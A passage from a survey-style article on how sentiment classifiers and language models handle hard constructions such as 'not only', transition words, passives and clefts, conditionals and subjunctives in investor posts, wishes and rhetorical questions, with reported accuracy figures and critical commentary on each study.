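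Chinese has the same problem. The usual words for "not only", such as 不僅 and 不只, contain 不, the ordinary character for "not". 不過 ("however") contains it too. A program that searches for 不 can therefore mistake a contrast for negation as well.

A rule that gives extra weight to the clause after "but" does little harm in "not only … but also" sentences, because both halves have the same polarity. Making the program skip "not only" fixes the most common case, but the program also needs entries for "not just", "not merely" and similar phrases.

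Trained classifiers should be less vulnerable because, as Barnes and colleagues found, they tend to ignore negations, which is correct here. They may even learn to associate the phrase with positive sentiment, since 不僅…也 ("not only … also") is one of the five links with the largest share of favourable sentences in the Chinese corpus. Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for sentiment classifiers on "not only", so this is an expectation based on correlations.

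### Learning a weight for each link

Wang and colleagues had a program learn how much each kind of link should count. They took 53,040 reviews from a Chinese shopping site where customers enter strong points and shortcomings in separate boxes, which supplied the labels. The program works in four steps:

1. It splits the review at punctuation marks.
2. An existing classifier gives each piece a score of +1, 0 or -1.
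3. The program tags each piece by its linking word, such as "but" or "moreover".
4. It multiplies each score by the weight for its tag, then adds up the results and a constant.

One of their examples praises a phone's screen, controls and call quality. It then criticizes the phone's looks after "but" and its battery after "moreover", and concludes after "in general" that it isn't worth buying. With equal weights, the score is 3 - 3 = 0. If "but" and "in general" each had a weight of 2, the score would be 3 - 2 - 1 - 2 = -2, which is correctly negative. "Moreover" needs no extra weight because it continues the criticism that "but" began.

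The learned weights are consistent with this. Equal weights gave an F-score of 83.86, and separate weights for every kind of link raised it to 84.86. The best result, 85.28, came from a search that kept a separate weight only where it helped. It kept separate weights for contrast, cause, condition and generalization ("in general") but not for progression, although progression was the most frequent link after contrast. The separate boxes may explain why the gain is modest, since a customer listing strong points has little reason to mention a flaw.

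In *Sentence Level Fine-grained Emotion Computation Based on Dependency Syntax Improvement Dictionary*, Feng, Ju and colleagues added clause weights to a lexicon-based method for sorting Chinese microblog posts by emotion. The method reached an F1 of 81.37%. They did not publish the weights, and they kept only posts on which all five annotators agreed, which probably removed many of the difficult ones.

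### Cutting the sentence at the transition word

The clearest measurement of errors on transitions comes from *Sentiment Classification Based on Piecewise Pooling Convolutional Neural Network* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), by a Chinese team that tested only English text. The team started from a simple convolutional network like the one to which Hu and colleagues added the "but" rule. The team's starting network keeps one match per pattern, so in a review that calls a film beautifully filmed and well acted "but admittedly problematic" in its story, it may keep "well" and lose "problematic".

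Their version splits the sentence at the transition word and keeps each pattern's strongest match on each side. With 300 patterns, the last layer receives 600 numbers instead of 300, in a fixed order, so it can learn to give the second part more weight. But it uses the same weights whichever transition word splits the sentence, so it has no direct way to learn that "but" emphasises the part after it, while a mid-sentence "although" emphasises the part before it.

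The researchers then split three collections into sentences with and without a transition word, and trained and tested each network separately on each part. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the collections.

| Network | SST-2, with | SST-2, without | Product reviews, with | Product reviews, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One match per pattern | 79.3 | 85.7 | 73.7 | 85.2 |
| Several matches per pattern | 79.6 | 85.2 | 74.6 | 85.0 |
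| One match on each side of the cut | 80.2 | 85.9 | 76.8 | 85.1 |

The ordinary network misclassified 26.3% of the product reviews with a transition word and 14.8% of the others. Cutting the sentence narrowed this gap by about a quarter, and by less in SST-2.

The gap is hard to interpret for two reasons. The parts with transition words were smaller (1,489 product reviews against 2,286), so the networks had less to learn from. The list of 179 "transition words" also came from two websites on linking words in general, and it matched 39% of the SST-2 sentences, while only about 11% have the form "A but B". Many of the matched sentences therefore probably contain no turn, which would mean the table understates how hard turns are. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026.

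### Telling a model where the conjunction is

Zhao, Zan and colleagues did work on Chinese text. They started from ERNIE, a Chinese relative of BERT, and gave it the positions of conjunctions that mark transition, progression, choice or coordination. Each character receives a bonus that depends on its distance d from the conjunction:

bonus = 1 - 1 / (1 + e^(-d))

The bonus is 0.5 at the conjunction, 0.27 one character away, 0.12 at two and 0.05 at three. The model multiplies it by a learned factor, which ended up close to 1, and adds it to the attention score, which determines how much the model draws on that character. The formula is the same for transitive and progressive constructions, and the bonus is the same size before and after the conjunction. It marks the conjunction's position, but the model still has to work out which clause decides the sentiment.

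The full model also changes how each layer mixes its input with its output. The table shows the published accuracies as numbers of misclassified texts.

| Collection | Test texts | ERNIE | With positions | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAE2013 | 544 | 23 | 22 | 18 |
| NLPCC2014 | 2,500 | 478 | 477 | 473 |
| Camera reviews | 481 | 33 | 34 | 27 |
| Phone reviews | 529 | 52 | 49 | 47 |

Conjunction positions alone corrected one text in each of the first two collections and three phone reviews, but caused one more error on camera reviews. Differences this small could come from random variation in training. Either ERNIE already made good use of conjunctions, or marking them this way doesn't help much.

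The researchers print two reviews that ERNIE wrongly labelled negative and the full model labelled correctly. In one, a buyer thought at first that a book looked pirated, "but" found it genuine, complete and very good. This resembles the CheckList sentence about the plane that wasn't awful. The other review compares a book with a well-known business novel and adds that it is "moreover" thick and well worth the money. This is the only documented error on an escalation, and "moreover" may not have caused it, because the business novel's title contains the Chinese word for "trap". The study does not report how often either model failed on each kind of conjunction.

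### The progressive in Italian

Verb forms pose a different problem because they can convey attitude without linking clauses or reversing meaning. Linguists have observed that speakers of English, German, Dutch and French sometimes use the progressive to show irritation or surprise. "You are always losing your keys" sounds more annoyed than "You always lose your keys". Viola (2023), in *On the use of sentiment analysis for linguistics research*, used a sentiment classifier to look for the same tendency in Italian.

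The classifier, FEEL-IT, is a BERT-type model fine-tuned on Italian tweets that people had labelled with anger, fear, joy or sadness. It counts joy as positive and the other three as negative, and has no neutral label. Viola applied it to 238,556 words from legal texts, news and Wikipedia, and selected 628 sentences with a gerund or progressive verb. FEEL-IT labelled 469 of them negative and 159 positive.

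The correlation between verb form and negative label was statistically significant (p = 0.036) but extremely weak, at 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The published test values imply a comparison of about 13,300 sentences. If these were the 628 and the rest of the collection, the classifier would have labelled about 71% of the other sentences negative, compared with 75% of the 628. The collection contains laws, news and encyclopaedia articles, so such a high share of negative labels probably reflects something other than negative feeling, such as the lack of a neutral label.

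The paper's counts are also inconsistent, with 377 gerund or progressive verbs in total but 382 and 248 in two verb classes. Italian gerunds have non-progressive uses too, as in "Sbagliando si impara" ("one learns by making mistakes").

Viola acknowledges that it is often unclear whether a classifier detects the writer's attitude or the polarity of the events described. For example, the classifier labelled as anger a sentence reporting that health costs "are exploding" for reasons unrelated to better services, though the writer may not have meant to express anger. She says that human annotators agree on sentiment in 60–65% of cases at best, and that a model trained on one kind of text will probably misclassify another. Her own study has this limitation because it used a tweet classifier on legal and news texts. She recommends treating such results as exploratory and as an approximation of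 human judgement.

The correlation may also be circular. If people on Twitter often complain in the progressive, the classifier may have learned to treat the form itself as negative. It would then produce the correlation even on sentences whose writers felt nothing. Rewriting each progressive in the simple present and checking whether the label changes would separate the effect of the form from that of the subject matter. "Health costs explode" would presumably still be labelled negative. Viola did not run this test, and nobody appears to have run it on a newer model.

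### Transitive headlines and sympathy

Greene and Resnik (2009), in *More than Words*, varied the wording while keeping the event the same. They begin with an invented accident in which a soldier either "veered his jeep" into a market and killed three civilians, or his jeep veered into the market, "causing three civilian deaths". The wording is almost the same, but a prosecutor would choose the first version and a defence lawyer would choose the second.

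To test this intuition, they wrote short news stories about killings and gave each one three possible headlines:

- transitive: "Man suffocates 24-year old woman"
- with the act as a noun: "Suffocation kills 24-year-old woman"
- passive: "24-year-old woman is suffocated"

Thirty-one people rated how sympathetic the headlines were to the killer on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the transitive headlines significantly less sympathetic than either alternative. This controlled experiment is stronger evidence that grammar affects readers than a correlation in existing texts would be.

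The explanation for the effect is less secure. Another 18 people had rated similar descriptions for properties such as whether the subject chose to be involved. Perceived choice was the best single predictor of low sympathy (correlation -0.78). Together with the verb and a measure of how clearly the event ends, it accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. But there were only 24 sentences, and half of the comparison was between a person and an event, such as a suffocation, as the subject. An event can't choose to be involved, so the ratings of choice may mostly reflect which headline form people were reading.

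All three headlines are negative, so an ordinary polarity label cannot distinguish them. Greene and Resnik therefore turned to the related task of identifying which side a writer is on. They collected 596 documents from websites in favour of the death penalty and 596 from sites against it. Their program recorded important verbs together with their grammatical roles, for example that "murder" has an object or that "prisoner" is the subject. It counted "kill" without an object, as in allowing an inmate "to kill again", as a separate feature. They trained the program on one website from each side and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed by recognising a site's style.

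Accuracy was 82.1% with features from 14 verbs, mostly of killing, against 68.4% with the same number of common word pairs. With 117 verbs typical of the subject, it was 88.1%, against 72.0%. In a smaller test, features from 14 other frequent verbs gave no advantage. This shows that the choice of verbs matters, but isolating the effect of grammar would have required a comparison with a program that used the same verbs and nouns without grammatical roles.

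A second test used essays by Israeli and Palestinian writers. When the program trained on guest writers and tested on the site's two editors, it averaged 95.4% over 423 settings, compared with 93.5% for the best earlier method. When it trained on the editors and tested on the guests, it averaged 83.1%, below that method's 85.9%. Grammatical features can help identify a writer's viewpoint, but these results do not show that sentiment classifiers misread transitive sentences.

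### Passives and clefts in language models

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (July 2026), Huang, Padó and Weeber ran a similar experiment on language models. They asked four open-weight models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements from 1 to 7. They then reworded the statements. Some rewordings kept the meaning but used passives, clefts such as "It is X that …" and "What … is X", or phrases such as "make a request" for "request". Others reversed the meaning with "not" or an opposite word. Each model answered every version 30 times.

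The table gives the typical shift in a model's average answer, in scale points, calculated from the published variances.

| Rewrite | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| "It is X that …" | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "What … is X" | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "Make a request" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Passives and clefts moved the answers by about half a point to a little over one point. The answers of the larger model in each family moved less, partly because the larger models gave more answers near neutral. Answers leaned the wrong way most often with "not" and opposite words, where the model often failed to change sides. Combining constructions made this worse. When a statement had both "not" and a "What … is X" cleft, between 29% and 48% of the clear answers were on the wrong side.

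Some of the shifts may be reasonable. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests that they should not be able to request anything else, so a reader could agree with it less than with the plain statement. The researchers checked the rewrites by hand but accept that the meaning may still differ slightly. The models were also rating how much they agreed with a policy. These ratings have no correct answer, so a shift is an inconsistency rather than a misread sentiment.

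The researchers used activation patching to locate the shifts inside the networks. They ran a model on the original statement, saved its internal state at the last word of the prompt, and copied that state into the run on the reworded statement. If the original answer returned, the copied state was enough to account for the difference. Copying the complete output of a middle or late layer worked best, and the pattern was similar for all the rewrites they traced. For passives, they traced only the smallest Gemma model because the others changed their answers too rarely. Late in the network, the state at the last word already contains most of the answer, so copying it is bound to restore the original answer. This does not show where the model first handles a passive differently from an active sentence.

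## Subjunctive and conditional sentences: posts about shares

When a guest writes "I would have loved the room if it had been bigger", the only sentiment word, "loved", describes a feeling the guest never had. Readers work out the complaint from the grammar, because "if it had been bigger" implies that the room was small.

In one respect, irrealis forms like this one are harder than negation, because "not" signals that something is false, while "would" and "if" signal only that the writer isn't asserting it. The writer may think it is false, hope it is true or not know. The table shows four sentences about a hotel room.

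| Sentence | Does the writer love the room? | Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| I love this room. | yes | positive |
| I would have loved the room if it had been bigger. | no | negative |
| I will love the room if it is quiet. | too early to say | neutral |
| I would love to stay in this room again. | yes | positive |

A program that always counts "love" as praise misreads both the complaint about the small room and the wish to return and try another room. A program that ignores the word misses both, and one that counts it as criticism misreads the wish as a complaint.

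### Eight classifiers on posts about shares

The most detailed count of irrealis among classifier errors comes from investors' posts. Xing, Malandri and colleagues (2020), in *Financial Sentiment Analysis*, collected 55,171 posts from StockTwits, a social network for investors, between June and August 2019. Users can mark a post as bullish if they expect the price to rise, or bearish if they expect it to fall. The researchers kept the 20,675 marked posts and treated bullish as positive and bearish as negative. They set aside 6,218 of these posts for testing, 4,542 positive and 1,676 negative.

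For comparison, they used Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, with 560,000 for training and 38,000 for testing, half of them positive.

Three of the eight classifiers are lexicon-based. OpinionLex counts positive and negative words from a list of about 6,800. L&M does the same with a word list for financial texts, and SenticNet adds phrases and some grammar rules. All three handle negation as SO-CAL does. Two others, SVM and fastText, are bag-of-words models with learned weights. The remaining three are neural networks that can use word order: a BiLSTM, a variant called S-LSTM, and BERT. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

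| Classifier | Share posts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionLex | 69.3 | 67.1 |
| SenticNet | 54.5 | 73.0 |
| L&M | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| SVM | 76.9 | 93.8 |
| fastText | 76.0 | 93.6 |
| BiLSTM | 73.7 | 92.0 |
| S-LSTM | 75.1 | 91.5 |
| BERT | 76.9 | 95.7 |
| Average | 71.6 | 84.4 |

The share posts were much harder to classify, even harder than the scores in the table suggest. Because 73.0% of the test posts are positive, a program that always answered "positive" would score higher than the average classifier and only about four points lower than BERT. On Yelp the same program would score 50%. BERT did no better on the posts than SVM, which ignores word order.

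Difficult grammar is only one possible reason. The classifiers learned from about 14,500 posts, compared with 560,000 reviews. Many posts also leave out information readers need. The full text of one is "$TSLA 200 tomorrow XD". Tesla's share price was 219.62 that day, so the writer was predicting a fall, but a reader couldn't tell that from the text alone.

### Irrealis among the shared errors

Xing and colleagues then examined 384 posts that the classifiers tended to misread. These were the 147 negative posts that all eight classifiers got wrong and the 237 positive posts that fewer than four got right. The positive posts could therefore include some that BERT had labelled correctly.

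The paper does not explain the difference. Most of the trained classifiers leaned towards "positive", so there may be few positive posts that all eight misclassified. Not all of the 384 posts were misclassified by all eight, and those with a negative label are harder on average.

The researchers found six linguistic features common in these posts and estimated how common each was in the test posts generally. They did the same for Yelp, using 384 shared errors and 384 random reviews. The table gives the percentage of texts with each feature.

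| Feature | Test posts | Misread posts | Test reviews | Misread reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrealis | 1.75 | 5.73 | 1.74 | 11.68 |
| Rhetoric, including rhetorical questions and sarcasm | 1.95 | 6.51 | 1.50 | 1.82 |
| Opinion about someone else's opinion | 2.00 | 10.16 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Several possible targets | 2.08 | 14.58 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Unrecognised words | 9.50 | 10.94 | 1.95 | 2.60 |
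| Facts outside the text | 2.01 | 5.21 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Irrealis appeared in 22 of the 384 misread posts, a share 3.3 times as high as among all test posts. In the reviews, its share was 6.7 times as high among the errors as in the test set, and no other feature's share was even twice as high. The difficulty with irrealis is therefore not limited to investors' language.

Subjunctive and conditional sentences still account for a small part of the errors. The six features together cover at most 53% of the misread posts and 18% of the misread reviews. A more common problem in the posts was that the writer mentioned several things and the classifier had to identify which one the opinion was about. For example, one writer said a drug company should worry about a rival's technology, and the post is labelled positive because the writer was praising the rival.

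Xing and colleagues divide irrealis into three types and illustrate each:

- **Conditional.** One writer says that if a "better opportunity" to sell long-term holdings existed, it would come this month. The researchers read this as pessimistic, because the writer thinks that now is the time to sell. "Better opportunity" sounds positive.
- **Subjunctive.** "Would be shocked if this closes under 1900 tmrw" is positive, they say, and "would be amazing if it touch 210 tomorrow" is negative.
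- **Imperative.** "2 negative articles paid for by short sellers. Dont believe them!" is positive. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, and the writer is telling others to ignore the bad news.

The grammar may not cause all of these errors, because some of the posts stay hard to classify when reworded as direct statements. "This month is the best opportunity to exit" still contains "best opportunity", and "The two negative articles are false" still contains "negative" and "false". A classifier that misread the original posts would probably misread these too. "This will close above 1900 tomorrow" is much easier to classify than the version with "shocked", so the subjunctive is more likely to have caused that error.

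### Could a reader recover the label?

Readers have to make two inferences to understand "Would be shocked if this closes under 1900 tmrw". People are shocked by things they did not expect, so the writer does not expect a close under 1,900. The writer therefore expects the price to hold up, which makes the post positive even though "shocked" and "under" both suggest negative sentiment.

Xing and colleagues interpret "would be amazing if it touch 210 tomorrow" in the same way. They take the writer's amazement as a sign of doubt that the price will reach 210, so they read the post as negative. But "it would be amazing if" is also a common way to express a hope, as in "It would be amazing if you could come", whereas "shocked" does not usually suggest hope. The post has at least three plausible readings.

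| What the writer may mean | Current price | Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| I hope it rises to 210. | below 210 | positive |
| I don't believe it can rise to 210. | below 210 | negative |
| I have bet on a fall and hope it drops to 210. | above 210 | negative |

The post gives neither the current price nor the writer's position. Even a reader who knew the price was below 210 would have to choose between hope and disbelief, and most would probably choose hope and read the post as positive. If the post is one of the 147 negative ones, all eight classifiers must also have labelled it positive.

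Xing and colleagues say that classifiers fail here because they don't detect the subjunctive and respond only to "amazing". However, a program that recognised the subjunctive perfectly would still have to make the same choice as the reader. A rule that reversed the sentiment of words after "would be" would classify both posts correctly, but it would also label "It would be great to stay here again" as a complaint.

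The researchers checked the writers' labels by hand and found them to be of high quality, but they also say that some posts are barely understandable without the label. Both can be true because the label records what the writer believed, which the text may not convey. Someone who can already see the label can confirm only that the post is compatible with it.

A better check would be to have several people classify each post without seeing its label, much as Krishna and colleagues did for sentences with "but". If most readers called the "amazing" post positive, it would not be a fair example of a classifier error. Xing and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how many of the 22 irrealis posts a good classifier should get right.

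### Separate classifiers for conditional sentences

Xing and colleagues recommend dividing sentiment analysis into smaller problems and handling each separately. Narayanan, Liu and Choudhary (2009), in *Sentiment Analysis of Conditional Sentences*, had already tried this for sentences with "if", "unless" and similar words. Such sentences made up 5% to 10% of those in the product forums they examined.

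That frequency casts doubt on how Xing and colleagues counted. If about 8% of sentences are conditional, roughly a third of five-sentence reviews should contain at least one, yet they found irrealis in only 1.74% of the Yelp test reviews. The two kinds of text differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. They may have counted irrealis only where it seemed to affect the polarity, which is harder to judge consistently than whether a sentence contains "if".

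Narayanan and colleagues tried to identify the polarity of the opinion on each topic in a sentence, such as a phone or its sound quality. The writer of "If your Nokia phone is not good, buy this great Samsung phone" praises the Samsung but gives no opinion of the Nokia, although the first clause would be a complaint without "if".

They used verb tense as a clue to whether the writer thinks a situation is real. The examples in the table are theirs, and the last column is an interpretation of what each example implies.

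| Tenses | Example | Opinion implied |
|---|---|---|
| present, present | If you heat water, it boils. | none |
| present, "will" | If the acceleration is good, I will buy it. | none yet |
| past, "would" | If the cell phone was robust, I would consider buying it. | negative: it isn't robust |
| past perfect, "would have" | If I had bought the a767, I would have hated it. | negative |

Tense helps a classifier, but it doesn't determine polarity. "I would have hated it" and "I would have loved the room if it had been bigger" have the same tenses and both express a negative opinion, although one contains "hated" and the other "loved". The classifier has to work out which part of each situation is imaginary. The writer of the first sentence never bought the product, and "hated" conveys their opinion of it. The hotel guest did have the room, and "loved" describes a bigger room that did not exist.

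The researchers labelled 1,378 conditional sentences from five forums and used the roughly 900 that contained a sentiment word. The condition, which is the part after "if", expressed no opinion in 86% of cases. The main clause was neutral in only 34%. They then trained three versions of a classifier:

1. One version classified the condition and the main clause separately and gave each topic the label of its clause.
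2. Another looked only at the main clause and gave its label to every topic in the sentence.
3. The last used the whole sentence and judged each topic individually.

The whole-sentence version also used a score based on the sentiment words near the topic. Each positive word adds 1/D to the score and each negative word subtracts 1/D, where D is the word's distance from the topic in words. For the Samsung phone in the example, "great" is one word away and "good" is four, so the score is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. For the Nokia phone, "good" is three words away and "great" is six, so the score is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. Because the Nokia score is positive, the classifier needs other information, such as the word "not" and the Nokia phone's position in the condition, to avoid treating the score as praise.

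| Version | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Each clause separately | 43.2% | 53.3% |
| Main clause only | 73.3% | 58.7% |
| Whole sentence | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| Always "positive" | about 62% | 43.5% |

The main clause was enough to classify topics as positive or negative, but when neutral topics were included, the version that could also use the condition was nine points better. This makes sense, since a condition often shows that the writer is expressing no opinion. Information about tenses raised accuracy from 61.4% to 64.6%, a statistically significant gain.

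People had marked the topics for the classifiers beforehand, which wouldn't happen in normal use. Narayanan and colleagues also didn't compare them with a general sentiment classifier trained on all kinds of sentences, so the study doesn't show that conditionals need a separate classifier. The best version still got almost a third of the topics wrong, which shows that conditionals were hard for the methods of 2009.

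### Ignoring conditions and leaving them unlabelled

A much simpler method is to ignore sentiment in conditional clauses. *Exploiting the Unique Expression for Improved Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering Text* adds a rule to SentiStrength, for developers' messages, that skips every sentiment word in a clause with "if" or "unless", on the grounds that such clauses express no real sentiment. SentiStrength labels the message "If you're really worried about this, Java is not the language for you" negative because of "worried". With the new rule, it labels the message neutral, which matches the human label.

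The full set of new rules raised accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1% on one collection of programmers' posts and from 81.6% to 86.3% on another. It made little difference on app reviews and slightly reduced accuracy on comments from a bug-tracking system. These figures are for all the rules together, so they don't show how much the rule about conditions contributed.

Another solution is to exclude conditionals when labelling the data. For *Challenges for Open-domain Targeted Sentiment Analysis*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2022) collected 6,013 reviews, news articles and financial sentences in which annotators marked every item that a writer praised or criticised. The guidelines tell annotators not to mark non-factual content in conditional or subjunctive sentences, so they should mark nothing in a company's warning that its results could suffer if the Asia Pacific market grows less than expected.

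The guidelines are slightly unclear because the rule excludes non-factual content, but the reason given for the example is that the whole sentence is conditional. An investor might well see the warning as negative. But a customer's remark "I WOULD buy from them again" counts as praise of the seller, so "would" alone doesn't exclude a sentence.

The three approaches give three different answers for "I would have loved the room if it had been bigger":

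- Narayanan and colleagues ask for the writer's opinion of each topic, so the correct label for the room is negative.
- The 2021 program ignores "if it had been bigger" but counts "loved", which is in the main clause, and labels the sentence positive. This is wrong even by the standard of its own developers, who hold that the subjunctive expresses no real sentiment.
- Under the guidelines of Luo and colleagues, annotators would leave the sentence unmarked.

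The approaches label some other conditionals the same way, as the table shows. The labels in the 2009 column for the car and the phone come from the study, and the other entries follow from each approach's rules.

| Sentence | 2009 labels | 2021 program | 2022 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| If someone makes a beautiful and reliable car, I will buy it. | neutral | neutral | no label |
| If you want a phone with good voice quality, buy this Nokia phone. | positive | neutral | no label |
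| I would have loved the room if it had been bigger. | negative | positive | no label |

Some of the disagreement is about what sentiment analysis is for. A hotel manager wants to know that the guest found the room too small. Someone studying developers' moods may not care that a programmer thinks Java is unsuitable for a task, as long as the programmer isn't upset. A label that suits one purpose can be wrong for the other, so a classifier that correctly recognised the guest's complaint would be marked wrong on a collection where all conditionals are labelled neutral.

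The StockTwits labels follow another standard. The collection includes only posts that their writers had marked, so every conditional post in it is labelled positive or negative, even if its text expresses no clear opinion.

### Wishes

Wishes cause the same problem without "if". Negi and Buitelaar (2015), in *Curse or Boon?*, give the example "I wish it tasted as amazing as it looked", which is not positive despite "amazing". A wish can also be a complaint without any strong sentiment word, as in "I wish canon would work out some way for that issue". A subjunctive can also be praise, as in their example "But if it weren't so big, it wouldn't be nearly so fun."

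Negi and Buitelaar did not try to determine the polarity of such sentences. They asked whether the grammar of the subjunctive could help a program find wishes and suggestions, which companies may want to read. They collected 229 subjunctive sentences from grammar websites and extracted typical features:

- the word "if"
- 28 verbs of wishing, advising and the like
- common sequences of word types, such as a pronoun followed by a verb and another pronoun
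- common grammatical links between words

They tested these features on 6,379 sentences from political discussions (34% wishes) and 1,235 from product reviews (12% wishes). The table gives the probability that the classifier ranks a random wish above a random non-wish, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Information used | Wishes in politics | Wishes in product reviews | Suggestions in product reviews |
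|---|---|---|---|
| Individual words | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Subjunctive features | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The subjunctive features helped a little in detecting wishes and hardly at all in detecting suggestions. In the product reviews, they found only 31% of the wishes, so a sentiment classifier that relied on them to treat wishes separately would miss most of them. Of the sentences they picked out, 41% were not wishes. Individual words did better in the political discussions, where "hope" and "wish" are strong clues and there was more text to learn from.

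### Tests of language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the count of irrealis errors with a model from 2025 or 2026, but the 2020 categories have influenced the design of newer systems. *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) describes HAD, a system for financial texts that gives each of five common error types to a separate language-model agent. The mood, rhetoric, dependency, aspect and reference agents match five of the six features that Xing and colleagues found. The system bases its answer on the agents' discussion of the text.

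Two studies from September 2026 include sentence types related to subjunctives and conditionals. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) reports accuracy on 1,200 financial news articles, 17% of which mainly contained forward-looking guidance, such as a company's forecasts. The table compares these with articles that express a simple opinion.

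| Classifier | Simple polarity | Forward-looking guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 64.1% | 49.1% |
| FinBERT, a BERT model for financial texts | 75.6% | 71.2% |
| LLaMA-3, a large language model | 81.2% | 82.6% |

The word list scored 15 points lower on forward-looking articles than on simple ones, and FinBERT about four points lower, while LLaMA-3 scored slightly higher. This suggests that large language models handle statements about future events well, but a forecast is usually easier to classify than a subjunctive. "We expect profits to rise" and "Profits rose" are both positive, so even a program that ignored "expect" would classify the forecast correctly.

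*Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) found a similar ranking of methods for sentences that express uncertainty. Word lists made the most errors, general language models made far fewer, and models specialised in finance made the fewest. But several of the finance models had trained on the collection the test sentences came from, so their results are weak evidence of how they would do on new text.

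More direct evidence comes from tests of whether models can recognise sentences about things that did not happen, a task called counterfactual detection. *Topic-aware Causal Intervention for Counterfactual Detection* (2024) cites a collection of product reviews for this task titled "I wish I would have loved this one, but I didn't". *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) includes a counterfactual detection test on Amazon reviews in its comparison of ten large language models with embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a program can then classify the text by finding labelled examples with similar numbers.

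The language models received only an instruction. Their accuracy ranged from 79.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 90.1% for Qwen3.6-27B. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model across all the tasks, reached 84.8%. On ordinary film reviews, the same ten models correctly classified between 96.8% and 98.0% of them as positive or negative. The best embedding model reached 93.0% on the counterfactual test.

The embedding models may have done better because the labelled examples showed them what the annotators counted as counterfactual. *IITK-RSA at SemEval-2020 Task 5* (2020), which describes an entry in a competition on the same task, reports that the team often disagreed about the training sentences. Their program wrongly classified as counterfactual a sentence that began "Even if the Prime Minister's deal had been passed on Tuesday". The sentence has the typical grammar of a counterfactual, but its point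 is that the government would still have had a great deal of legislation to pass. Some of the language models' errors may therefore be disagreements about the definition.

An older study, *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023), tested five language models on what would follow from an untrue situation. The models could override real-world knowledge, but most did so largely by responding to simple word cues. When the researchers controlled for these cues, only GPT-3 showed any sensitivity to the finer points of the grammar, and associations between words affected its answers too.

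A model that relied on such cues could easily recognise "I would have loved the room if it had been bigger" as counterfactual, because "would have" and "had been" are strong clues. It could still label it positive because of "loved". None of these tests would catch that error, because they cover only whether a sentence is counterfactual or what follows from it, not what the writer thinks of the room.

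## Rhetorical questions

A rhetorical question can have the same grammar as a real one, which *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024) calls a major challenge for detection. Conditional sentences are easier for a program to find because they usually contain "if" or "would".

To label a rhetorical question correctly, a classifier has to recognise that the speaker isn't looking for an answer, and then work out what the speaker is claiming. Most research covers only recognition, and the evidence on polarity is mostly single examples.

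### The implied answer

In a StockTwits post collected by Xing and colleagues, an investor wrote, "Who buys at 205? Not me." The literal question is who is buying, which implies that someone is. But the investor means that nobody should pay that price, so the post is bearish even though "buys" is a bullish word.

A rhetorical question usually implies an answer opposite in form to the question. "Who buys at 205?" has no negating word and implies "nobody", while "Who doesn't love a free breakfast?" has one and implies "everybody". There are exceptions, such as "Is the Pope Catholic?", which has no negating word but implies "yes". The linguist Romero notes in a handout that linguists commonly assume the implied answer is negative, and cites work that disputes this.

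The table shows how a program would do on five questions if it already knew which were rhetorical and reversed the polarity of the evaluative word in each of those. The first two questions come from Xing and colleagues, and "How fun is that?" comes from *Studying Rhetorically Ambiguous Questions* (Ikumariegbe, Blanco and Riloff, 2025). The other two are invented.

| Question | What the speaker means | Polarity | Label after reversal |
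|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys at 205? | Nobody should. | negative | negative |
| What recession?! | There is no recession. | positive | positive |
| Who doesn't love a free breakfast? | Everybody loves one. | positive | negative |
| What could be worse than airport food? | Nothing could. | negative | positive |
| How fun is that? | It is great fun. | positive | negative |

The rule fails on the last three for different reasons. "Doesn't" has already reversed "love" once, so the program would have to reverse it twice. The question about airport food denies that anything is worse, which makes the food the worst. "How fun is that?" is a stock phrase that doesn't deny anything. Knowing that a question is rhetorical therefore isn't enough to determine its polarity, even when the sentiment word is explicit.

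### The same words as a real question

"What's wrong with the pilot?" is neutral when an airline manager asks it on hearing that a pilot has called in sick, and a complaint when a passenger asks it after a third failed landing. A passenger might also ask it in reply to a friend who has been criticizing the whole crew, meaning that nothing is wrong with the pilot, which is mild praise. The text is identical in all three cases, so a classifier given only the question can label at most one of them correctly.

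Ikumariegbe and colleagues use "Why not?" to show that a question's meaning can depend on context. It means yes in reply to an invitation to coffee, but it is a request for a reason in reply to "Don't take the usual route". They cite an estimate that only about 15% of rhetorical questions are easy to tell from real ones, as "Do pigs fly?" is.

Neighbouring sentences often help identify a rhetorical question. Xing and colleagues say that a question is recognisable as rhetorical when an answer follows it, such as "Not me", or when it clashes with the statements around it. For example, one writer asks "What recession?!" after announcing plans to buy an iWatch and AirPods, which someone expecting hard times would be unlikely to do.

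### Documented misreadings

Xing and colleagues classify both share posts as "rhetoric", a category more than three times as common among the misread posts (25 of 384) as in the test set. But the category also covers sarcasm ("the Amazon board is hilarious") and personification (Tesla "fighting for its life"), and they give no separate count for questions, so there may have been only a handful. The category hardly stood out among the Yelp reviews.

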